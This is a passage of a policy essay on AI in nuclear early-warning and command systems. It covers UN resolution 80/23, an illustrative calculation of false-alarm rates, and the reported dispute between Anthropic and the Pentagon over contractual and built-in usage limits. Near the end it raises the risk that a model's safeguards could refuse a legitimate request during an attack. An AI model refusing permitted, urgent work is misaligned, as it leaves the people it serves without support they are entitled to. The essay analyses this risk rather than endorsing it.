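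Secrecy is a serious objection to any treaty on warning or planning software, but not to talks. If American and Chinese officers discussed what each side counts as a "decision", they might find that one side includes raising alert levels and the other does not. Neither would have to reveal any code, and knowing this would help each side interpret the other's behaviour in a crisis. Russia's preference for discussion among nuclear powers also supports holding this kind of meeting, even if it gave Moscow a convenient reason to vote no.

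### The price of forbidding too much

The Western objection to resolution 80/23 rests on the real possibility that a government might keep a worse warning system for fear of AI. The Federation of American Scientists' memo accepts that AI could process satellite and radar data quickly enough to give leaders more time. Braulio Fausto, disarmament adviser for Mexico, which sponsored the resolution, also acknowledges that AI might identify threats more accurately. But he told a forum in November 2026 that AI's speed could also leave less room for deliberation and de-escalation (Karim, 2026, *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons*).

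Which effect is larger depends on the kind of errors as well as their number. Suppose, with invented figures, that a warning system produces one serious false alarm every three years and that officers catch 99 in 100 of them, so that one goes uncaught about every 300 years. Suppose also that a learned filter halves these alarms but adds a new kind of false alarm once every 20 years. Total false alarms fall by about a third, and a ban on the filter would give up that reduction.

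But if the new errors look convincing and officers catch only 90 per cent of them, uncaught alarms double, to about one every 150 years. Although the filter reduces the total number of alarms, it makes the system safer only if officers catch more than about 97 per cent of the new errors.

A general ban on AI in nuclear command would therefore be a mistake if tests showed that officers could catch the new errors it introduces, but AI should not be generally permitted without such tests. Rules could reasonably differ by task. Software that looks for failing radio parts has little chance of misleading a president, and refusing it would make communications less reliable for no benefit. The case for restriction is strongest where a model filters the information leaders see and they have no separate evidence. Resolution 80/23 does not make these distinctions or ban AI. It calls for oversight, which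 is compatible with using a filter that has done well in tests.

### Limits set by a supplier

Companies can also restrict what a military does with AI. Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) reported that Anthropic enforced its limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance through its contracts and through safeguards built into its models. The Pentagon wanted the right to use the models for any lawful purpose. A hypothetical missile attack on the United States came up in the dispute that led to the company's exclusion.

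Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, first reported the exchange and dated it to early December 2025. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, asked whether Anthropic would refuse to help if hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and its models could stop them. According to people familiar with the administration's view, Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, answered that the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack. In the Philadelphia Inquirer's account, the meeting took place in January and the question concerned an intercontinental ballistic missile. A defence official in that account characterises Amodei's reply as an offer to work things out if the Pentagon called.

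Anthropic called this account "patently false". A spokesman said every version of the contract language the company had proposed would allow its models to support missile defence, and sources close to the company said it had offered an explicit exception for that purpose. Michael has since said publicly that the dispute grew out of a debate about AI in Golden Dome, according to SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*. The topic of the conversation is therefore well established, but Amodei's answer remains uncertain because each side's version comes from people with a stake in the dispute.

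The difference between the versions matters to anyone drafting such limits, because a rule that required a telephone call would be useless when a missile may be 15 minutes away, while an exception written into the contract beforehand would cause no delay. Both accounts concern shooting missiles down, not deciding whether to retaliate, and the limits Anthropic insisted on did not mention nuclear command.

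A supplier can impose limits without waiting for Congress or a treaty, but it has trouble finding out whether the customer observes them. It cannot enforce limits on classified uses if it has to ask a business partner what those uses are. Albergotti reports that an Anthropic employee asked Palantir what part Claude had played in the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. A Palantir executive took the question as disapproval and told the Pentagon, though Anthropic denies expressing concern.

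Safeguards inside a model would work even when the company could not see what the military was doing. But a model might refuse a legitimate request during an attack, and nuclear command systems must always work when the president needs them. A military could reduce that risk by testing for refusals beforehand or by using a different model. Other suppliers were available by late February 2026. Officials told The Washington Post that Google, OpenAI and xAI had agreed to allow their models to be used for "all lawful purposes" in unclassified work, and that xAI had also signed a deal for classified systems.

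Albergotti cites an argument from Lawfare that Congress should set these terms, instead of leaving a defence secretary and a chief executive to negotiate them. A contract that allows all lawful purposes adds no limits beyond those in law. For nuclear command, section 1638 protects the execution of the president's order, but it would not stop a supplier's model from selecting the three options on the president's screen.
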